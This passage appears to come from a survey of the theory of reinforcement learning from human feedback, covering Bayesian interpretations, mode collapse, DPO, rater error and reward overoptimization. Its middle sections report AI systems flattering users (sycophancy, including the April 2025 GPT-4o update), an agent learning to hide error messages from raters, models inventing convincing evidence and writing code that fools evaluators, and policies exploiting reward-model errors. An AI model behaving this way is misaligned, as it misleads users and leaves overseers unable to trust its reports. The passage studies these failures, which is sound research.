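Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, but acknowledge that it is only a proxy for what people want, that policies can exploit its errors, and that disagreement among raters makes it doubtful whether a true reward exists. They add that their account is of little help to developers choosing settings, and that it doesn't yet explain Bai and colleagues' finding that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy.

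The derivation may in fact explain part of this regularity. If the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the target for every value of $\beta$ satisfies

$$\text{gain in average score} = s\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

For other distributions, the relation holds approximately when the KL divergence is small. In the running example, it predicts a gain of 0.036, and the actual gain is 0.037. But the relation applies only to policies that have reached their target, and Bai and colleagues measured policies during training.

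### Three posteriors

Three different quantities in this debate go by the name of posterior:

| Unknown | Prior | Evidence | Role in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reward function predicts raters' choices | Whatever keeps the network from fitting its data too closely | Comparisons | Developers keep only the best-fitting function |
| Which response to give | The reference policy | "Optimality", as the score defines it | Policy training approximates it |
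| What people value | Assumptions about human goals | What people say and do, with a model of their mistakes | Standard RLHF never computes it |

The derivation gives only the posterior over responses. It treats $r$ as a known function and would work just as well if $r$ counted mentions of Paris. It therefore doesn't support the reward-inference reading, which is about how $r$ relates to what the raters' judgments are evidence of.

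The evidence in the Bayesian derivation is the assumption that the response is optimal. The reward model has already reduced human preferences to a score before that assumption enters. The language of the Bayesian account can obscure this. Korbak's thesis describes alignment as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about human preferences, which sounds like a claim about learning what people want.

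Even a complete posterior over reward functions would not be a posterior over what people value. Suppose a million raters share the user's false belief and choose B over A 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their choices make it almost certain that B's reward is about 0.405 higher than A's. Someone who knew the raters held this false belief could still think most of them would want the truth, and so judge A the better response.

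Conditioning on approval fits the derivation at least as well as conditioning on quality. It fits the two-response example better, because the event there is a rater's choice. Someone who holds the approval reading can accept all of the algebra and say that RLHF conditions the reference policy on raters approving of its responses. On that view, the rise from 30% to 39% is a correct update whether or not the user's belief is true.

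The same method could condition on quality, but it would need a different likelihood. Suppose the developers know that raters often share this false belief, and put the probability that B is the better response at 20%. Conditioning the reference policy on having written the better response gives

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.097$$

The policy would then agree with the user about 10% of the time instead of 39%. Both calculations use the same prior and update rule. The 20% comes from a judgment about the raters that has to be made before policy training begins.

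### Tuning beta, and targets that collapse

Another objection is that $\beta$ can take any positive value. When RLHF developers tune $\beta$, they adjust the weight of the evidence until the results look good, which nobody does in ordinary Bayesian inference. In the running example, B has a probability of 31% when $\beta = 10$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises this to 96%, as if B had won ten comparisons instead of one.

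Korbak and colleagues note that $\beta$ can be absorbed into the reward by dividing every score by it. The formula is then ordinary Bayesian updating again, but choosing $\beta$ is now part of choosing the likelihood. If the scores are the log-odds of raters' choices, only $\beta = 1$ counts each comparison once.

The choice of $\beta$ also undermines the claim that the penalty preserves variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, examined the target distribution itself. They compare any two responses by the formula

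$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially with the reward difference, so a small difference in reward can make an enormous difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 0.1 higher, it is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other under the target. A policy that matched this target perfectly would almost never give the other response. Such *mode collapse*, where a model keeps only one or a few of its good answers, is here the correct solution to the problem the developers set, although researchers often blame it on faulty training.

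Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses that earn equal rewards. Suppose the correction in the running example has two equally good wordings, and the reference policy uses one of them 15 times as often as the other. The ratio in the target is still 15 to 1 for every value of $\beta$. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1.

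When the rewards differ, $\beta$ determines whether a high score outweighs a low prior probability. In the running example, A and B are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.48, with B more likely under a weaker penalty and A more likely under a stronger one.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Their method sets a threshold for a good response and adjusts the reward of every response above it so that all of them have the same probability under the target distribution. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this improved quality and diversity.

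Korbak and colleagues suggested that the penalty keeps a model's output varied, but in these results it does so only when $\beta$ is large enough. The results also show why it helps to separate modelling from inference. If the target is concentrated on one response, a better training algorithm will only make the policy collapse more reliably.

Mode collapse can also come from poorly approximating a diverse target, as Dymetman shows for rewards of 0 or 1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct. In this limit the Bayesian description is literally true, because correctness is a real event and nobody has to invent a likelihood. But a network can rarely match the target exactly, and a small $\beta$ makes the objective depend much more on the share of correct answers than on their variety.

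In Dymetman's toy example, there are five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers much as the ideal does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the second policy scores better on the objective.

The derivation also needs a KL penalty and a fixed reference policy, but some recent work on verifiable rewards drops the penalty. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that the target is then the current policy's own output conditioned on success, so it moves whenever the policy does. They argue that random errors in the updates accumulate and the target gradually loses variety. One can still describe each step as an update on success, but the whole run no longer approximates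 one posterior.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the target distribution in reverse. If a policy is the target for some reward, one can recover that reward from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two scores. Substituting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ in terms of the policy alone:

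$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The first term on the right of the formula for $r$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, the best fit to a 60% vote for B is again a policy that gives B 39% of the time. B's implicit reward is 0.266 and A's is −0.140, a difference of 0.405.

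DPO makes RLHF look more like inference because it turns the whole procedure into a single statistical fit to the raters' choices. If raters chose response B because of a forged source, DPO would still raise the probability of B, just as training a separate reward model and then a policy would. DPO also returns one policy, with no record of how uncertain the implicit reward is. The dispute between the approval and reward-inference readings is therefore the same for DPO.

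DPO and standard RLHF can still behave differently when data is scarce. If B won the only comparison between A and B, the best fit gives B an infinitely higher score than A, as with a reward model without a prior. Unless something else limits the fit, DPO will therefore push the probability of A towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. In standard RLHF, if developers limit the scores while fitting the reward model, the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves.

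Pandey and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that brings back the reward model, using it instead of people to choose the winners among responses sampled from the reference policy. They trained both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and compared the results with the responses in the dataset. When the reward model judged, the second version's responses won 87% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary DPO, but when an independent language model judged, both won about 67% of the time.

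## When raters are wrong: approval and value come apart

In the running example, training raises the probability of response B, which agrees with the user, from 30% to 39% because 60% of raters chose it. If the user's belief is false and the raters were supposed to reward accuracy, those who chose B made a mistake, and the approval and reward-inference readings imply different actions.

### Two explanations of the same vote

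Suppose the developers consider two explanations of the vote. In the first, raters judge responses on their merits, with some random error, and B is better by 0.405. In the second, A, the correction, is better by 1, but raters favour any response that agrees with the user, which adds 1.405 to B's apparent value. B then appears to lead by 0.405, so both explanations predict that 60% of raters will choose it.

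Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give that evidence different probabilities. These two agree about every vote on this pair, so developers who start at even odds will still be at even odds after a million votes. At even odds, A's expected lead over B is

$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.405 \approx 0.30$$

A therefore has the higher expected value unless the explanation that favours B is more than 71% likely. If developers trained the policy on this expected lead with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would give B 24% of the time instead of 39%.

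RLHF moves towards B because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the better response is always more likely to win. Under that assumption, mistakes can make the vote closer but can't reverse it, which rules out a bias towards agreement. On the reward-inference reading, this is inference with a false model of the rater. It is not a mistake on the other two readings.

Developers could ask raters to compare the same two claims as answers to a neutral question, in which the user states no belief. If support for B fell to 27%, as a lead of 1 for A predicts, developers would know that raters had liked B for agreeing with the user. But they still wouldn't know whether the raters had made a mistake, because supporting the user might be part of what makes a response good. If support stayed at 60%, B might be better, or the raters might share the user's false belief. In both cases, developers have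 to assume something about the raters to conclude which response is better.

### Preferences and biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$.

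For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward function entirely. So even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour could not rule out any reward function. In the running example, the raters might be pursuing a reward in which B leads by 0.405, with some random error. They might equally be trying to minimise a reward in which A leads by 0.405, or they might want nothing in particular and choose B 60% of the time out of habit.

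Scientists usually escape this kind of result by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that a person sensibly pursues a goal is about as simple as the explanation that they perversely pursue its opposite. Absurd explanations, such as that people want to do exactly what they do and always succeed, are simpler still. A realistic explanation has to specify many particular biases and their strengths, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

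The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language, and the simplicity results apply only to languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. But the basic theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*.

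In the running example, a modest normative assumption would be enough, such as assuming that people who ask factual questions want true answers. Developers could ask users whether they agree, and most presumably would say yes. Those answers would also be behaviour, so giving them more weight than the raters' choices is itself a normative assumption, though one that is easy to defend. Reward inference is therefore still possible under the theorem, but it has to rely partly on something other than the raters' choices.

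### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unbiased raters can still make mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who has the right values and reasons well, apart from random noise, but sees only part of what the system did. Such a partial view is common when an assistant uses tools, because the user reads its answer without seeing the web pages or commands behind it.

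Let $s$ be what happened, $G(s)$ its true value, and $O(s)$ what the rater sees. The rater forms a belief $b(s' \mid O(s))$ about what might have happened, and judges by the average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} b\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

If the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these values, RLHF will learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ no matter how many comparisons the developers collect. The policy that maximizes $G_{\text{obs}}$ does whatever looks best to the rater.

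Lang and colleagues define two ways such a policy can go wrong, *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. Both definitions use *overestimation error*, the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or *underestimation error*, the amount by which it falls short. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation error and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation error but is actually worse.

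They prove that if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults. On average, a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. If a policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, it must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The result also applies to DPO.

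In one example, an agent installs software and the user reads a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log means either that it hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose an installation works half the time, and a success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. An open attempt is then worth 1 on average, and an attempt with errors hidden is worth 0. If the rater thinks the two explanations of an empty log are equally likely, an empty log looks worth −3, so hiding errors looks worth 1.5 on average, more than an open attempt. RLHF then teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The incentive disappears if the rater thinks the probability that an empty log means a hidden failure is more than two-thirds.

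Too much suspicion from the rater leads to overjustification. In one example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which creates a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

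### Modelling what raters believe

An obvious fix is to interpret feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew that the raters believed this could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward the hand for actually grasping the ball.

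Lang and Forré assume that people judge events by their features. If $\lambda_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $\epsilon_i$ how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $w_i$ how much the rater values it, then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i w_i, \qquad \text{value according to the rater} = \sum_i \epsilon_i w_i$$

Developers use the rater's beliefs and feedback to work out the weights $w_i$, then apply those weights to the features that are really present.

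In the running example, suppose that raters care only about accuracy. Because they share the user's false belief, they think B has a 70% chance of being accurate and A a 30% chance. B's lead of 0.405 must then equal 0.4 times the value of accuracy, so accuracy is worth about 1. Since A is in fact accurate and B is not, the same vote that made standard RLHF favour B now implies that A is better by about 1.

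But this requires developers to know which features the raters cared about, what the raters believed, and how they turned beliefs and values into choices. If the developers wrongly assumed that raters gave A the 70% chance, they would conclude that raters dislike accuracy. They couldn't detect the error from the choices alone, because both combinations of beliefs and values lead to the same vote.

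Even with a correct model of the rater's beliefs, the rater's choices may not be enough to determine their values. In the installation example, a successful attempt produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 6, their choices are consistent with valuing each case at 6. They are also consistent with valuing a success without hiding at −94 and a success with hiding at 106, and an agent trained on those values would hide errors.

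Lang and colleagues used a simulated rater to test a form of RLHF that takes the rater's beliefs into account on four versions of their examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The modified method found it in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted that the values would remain ambiguous. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors.

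Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs cover enough combinations of features. If raters thought that every accurate response was also friendly, for example, developers could not tell from their comparisons how much they valued each quality. Since nobody can list everything that raters care about and believe, Lang and Forré propose a more flexible model that can represent whatever the true one could. Developers might build it from a large language model's internal representations. The proposal is preliminary and theoretical, and it depends on being able to translate those representations into the concepts that people use.

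Raters also have beliefs about what a system will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) extend the regret model, in which people judge an action by how well an ideal agent could do afterwards. They propose that people instead consider how well they expect this particular agent to do. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good choice only if the driver is skilled.

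They tested the idea by showing people pairs of simulated driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. Some participants had first watched the car drive well and others had watched it crash. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards cautious driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from a third that had watched no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

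In simulations where an agent had to avoid cliffs, it usually did better when the simulated rater had accurate beliefs about its abilities, but not always. When the agent moved randomly half the time, it scored −7.4 on average if the rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater thought it never moved randomly. When it moved randomly 10% of the time, it did better if the rater thought it never did (3.1, compared with 1.5 if the rater knew).

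Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's limitations, or regularly showing them its current behaviour. This changes the raters' beliefs, so developers don't have to model those beliefs. Someone who holds the approval reading can accept this fix, because it changes what raters approve of.

### Sycophancy

The running example is a case of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, published at the ICML 2026 conference, derive exactly when training makes it worse. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. If the policy reaches its target distribution $\pi^*$, the change in the rate of agreement is

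$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the reference policy's agreeing responses have larger exponentiated scores, on average, than its other responses. In the running example, it is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.105$. Dividing by $Z = 1.15$ gives 0.091, so the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 39%. The change also depends on how often the reference policy agrees with the user. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same scores would raise the rate to 1.5%.

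Under a strong KL penalty, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections, and decreases if they score lower. If the penalty is weak, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average.

To trace the average scores back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a *mixed-pair bias statistic*. They take every pair of one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correction $y_0$, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreement, weighting the responses by their probabilities under the reference policy:

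$$M(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, agreeing responses score higher on average if and only if $M$ is positive. They can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose there are ten equally likely corrections and one agreeing response. Raters prefer the agreeing response to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth correction, which is excellent, 99% of the time. $M$ is then about −0.09, so the corrections score higher on average.

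To test how often reward models give higher scores to agreement than to correction, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the error had the higher average score.

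They then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of *best-of-N* selection, in which a system writes $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Larger values of $N$ made the chosen response more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The researchers had measured the gap on responses from a different model, so the prediction did not simply restate the same scores.

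The experiment shows that reward models often favour agreement, but it did not ask people to judge the same responses, so in some cases the reward model may have been wrong about what raters would prefer. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Judgment error therefore probably explains at least part of the gap. However, the reward models favoured the correction on most of the prompts, so raters' choices still carry a lot of information about accuracy.

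Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's false belief. In the running example the penalty is 0.405, which brings B back to 30%. To apply it, developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know that the user was wrong. They would then be overruling the raters based on other evidence, which the reward-inference reading allows. The researchers did not test this correction in training.

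### Raters misled by the trained model

Developers could measure a fixed bias in raters and correct for it. The problem is harder when training makes raters less accurate, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found with two models of 7 billion parameters, small even at the time. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. The researchers got the correct verdicts on answers from readers without a time limit, and on programs from full sets of software tests.

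Training raised approval but barely changed correctness:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions; general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs; simulated human testing | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

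Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models', so they weren't being lazy. The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator ran.

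The evaluators were real people, and their approval rose, so prediction error can't explain the result. The training succeeded on the approval reading, but on the reward-inference reading it made approval a weaker sign of correctness. Suppose evaluators accept correct answers 80% of the time. On the questions with the task-specific reward, approval would have roughly doubled the odds that an answer was correct before training (80/41), but multiplied them by only about 1.2 afterwards (80/65). A model of the raters that was accurate before training would have been inaccurate by the end.

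When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the original reward. The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the other results. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated how their evaluators worked, but no rater supplied the reward.

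The study also doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues tested their model with a detection method that uses a network's internal activity. The method almost perfectly identifies flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

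On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

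Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment. It gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. Still, it fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that feedback produces more sycophancy when the same people write the prompts and judge the responses. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms a false belief probably holds that belief.

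On the approval reading, the update succeeded with the users who tried it. Someone who holds that reading could still object that OpenAI had aimed for the wrong kind of approval. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first statement, in which it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users might have given lower ratings after a month of flattery. But if they had kept enjoying it, the approval reading would give no reason to withdraw the update.

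On the reward-inference reading, the ratings were evidence about the quality of the responses, and OpenAI had misread them. The company's later account is closer to this view. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly" and judged the update against the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. But people at OpenAI did this interpreting outside the training procedure. They decided that the ratings were misleading, restored the earlier version and promised that testers' doubts could block future releases even when users liked them.

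## Overoptimization explained as maximizing an imperfect predictor of approval

In the study by Wen and colleagues, people approved of the models' answers more often after training, although the answers were barely more correct. In another form of overoptimization, the reward model's score rises while raters come to like the responses less. The approval reading explains this simply, since training the policy to maximize an imperfect prediction of approval favours responses for which the prediction is too high.

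Researchers often treat this as a case of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They can't tell from the adage how much optimization is too much. Measuring this with human raters would be expensive, since the raters would have to judge new responses at every stage of many training runs.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human raters by using a model in their place. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the *gold* model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these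 labels and optimized against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-$n$ selection by proxy score, which gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$. The other method was proximal policy optimization, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

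$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects how fast the gold score improves early on, and $b$ reflects how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000 well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several, and it can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope approaches infinity.

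Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 drafts, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer's gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 drafts, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but that answer's gold score was −0.34. As Gao and colleagues warn, results on single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

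Optimizing against larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed about the same for every size of proxy while $b$ shrank, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies predicted the gold labels hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

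A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but both peaked at about the same KL divergence. To explain this, Gao and colleagues draw on the response-inference reading and suggest that a larger model may simply supply a better prior.

Gao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the KL penalty as a safeguard. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score once they had moved the same distance from the reference policy, so the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

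### What the gold score stands for

The gold model learned to predict contractors' choices, and in the experiment it replaces the contractors. The gap between proxy and gold scores is therefore prediction error. The experiment can't detect errors in the contractors' judgment, because it counts a response as good if the gold model scores it highly. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. A mismatch between the labels and what people intend would be another source of overoptimization, which their experiment excludes.

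The riddle illustrates the limitation. The proxy's top pick from 30,000 drafts was an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment counts the pothole as the better answer. Anyone who knows the riddle would say the gold model got it wrong, but the experiment doesn't record that error.

The gold labels are also more consistent than human ones, since the same pair always gets the same label and no two raters disagree. The proxies' mistakes therefore came from their limited size and data and from how far the policies moved from the responses the proxies were trained on.

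### How optimization finds the errors

The running example can show how a rising score and falling approval come from the same reward model. Suppose the reference policy writes the correction A 70% of the time, the agreeing response B 29.9% of the time, and a rambling response D 0.1% of the time. Raters' choices would give A a score of 0, B 0.405 and D −1. The reward model is right about A and B, but it has seen almost nothing like D and gives it a score of 4. The target distribution for different values of $\beta$ is then as follows:

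| $\beta$ | Probability of D | Average reward-model score | Average score from raters' real choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.166 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 2.80 | −0.62 |

At $\beta = 2$ approval has improved, mostly because B has become more common. With a weaker penalty, D becomes the most common response, and the average score rises fastest just as approval falls sharply. The policy occasionally writes D by chance, and each time the update makes D much more likely because its score is so high. This can happen without the policy having any knowledge of the reward model's weaknesses.

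*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the starting model writes a poor response 2% of the time and the reward model scores that response highest. In both examples, a higher reward still tends to mean a better response across the starting model's ordinary output. If developers tested the reward model on random pairs from the reference policy, only about 1 pair in 500 would include D, and the reward model would look excellent.

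### Errors that slow improvement and errors that reverse it

Not every prediction error makes approval fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise that has nothing to do with the gold score, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues show that a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ then has an expected gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

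If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, call this effect *regressional* Goodhart. It can't explain a decline in the gold score, because it never makes that score fall, however hard the system optimizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the eventual decline in true reward mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, where optimization reaches responses unlike any in the reward model's training data and a pattern from that data no longer holds. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The paper interprets regressional errors as reducing $a$ and extremal errors as mostly responsible for $b$.

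*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that the frequency of very large errors also matters. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of it exceeding a size $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The paper proves that if errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

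Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the true quality of responses isn't also heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can be hardly any better, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

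The trick isn't worthwhile when errors are light-tailed. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit.

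This result requires the reward model's errors to be independent of quality. In a case adapted from one of theirs, quality is normally distributed, and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly. For responses within one standard deviation of average quality, its errors are normally distributed with twice the standard deviation of quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the highest scores go to middling responses that the reward model overrates, so quality never rises more than about one standard deviation above the average, however strict the selection.

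Kwa and colleagues then examined two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was less clear how to classify the distribution of Starling's scores for random strings. The researchers also searched directly for strings that Starling would score very highly. The best string they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

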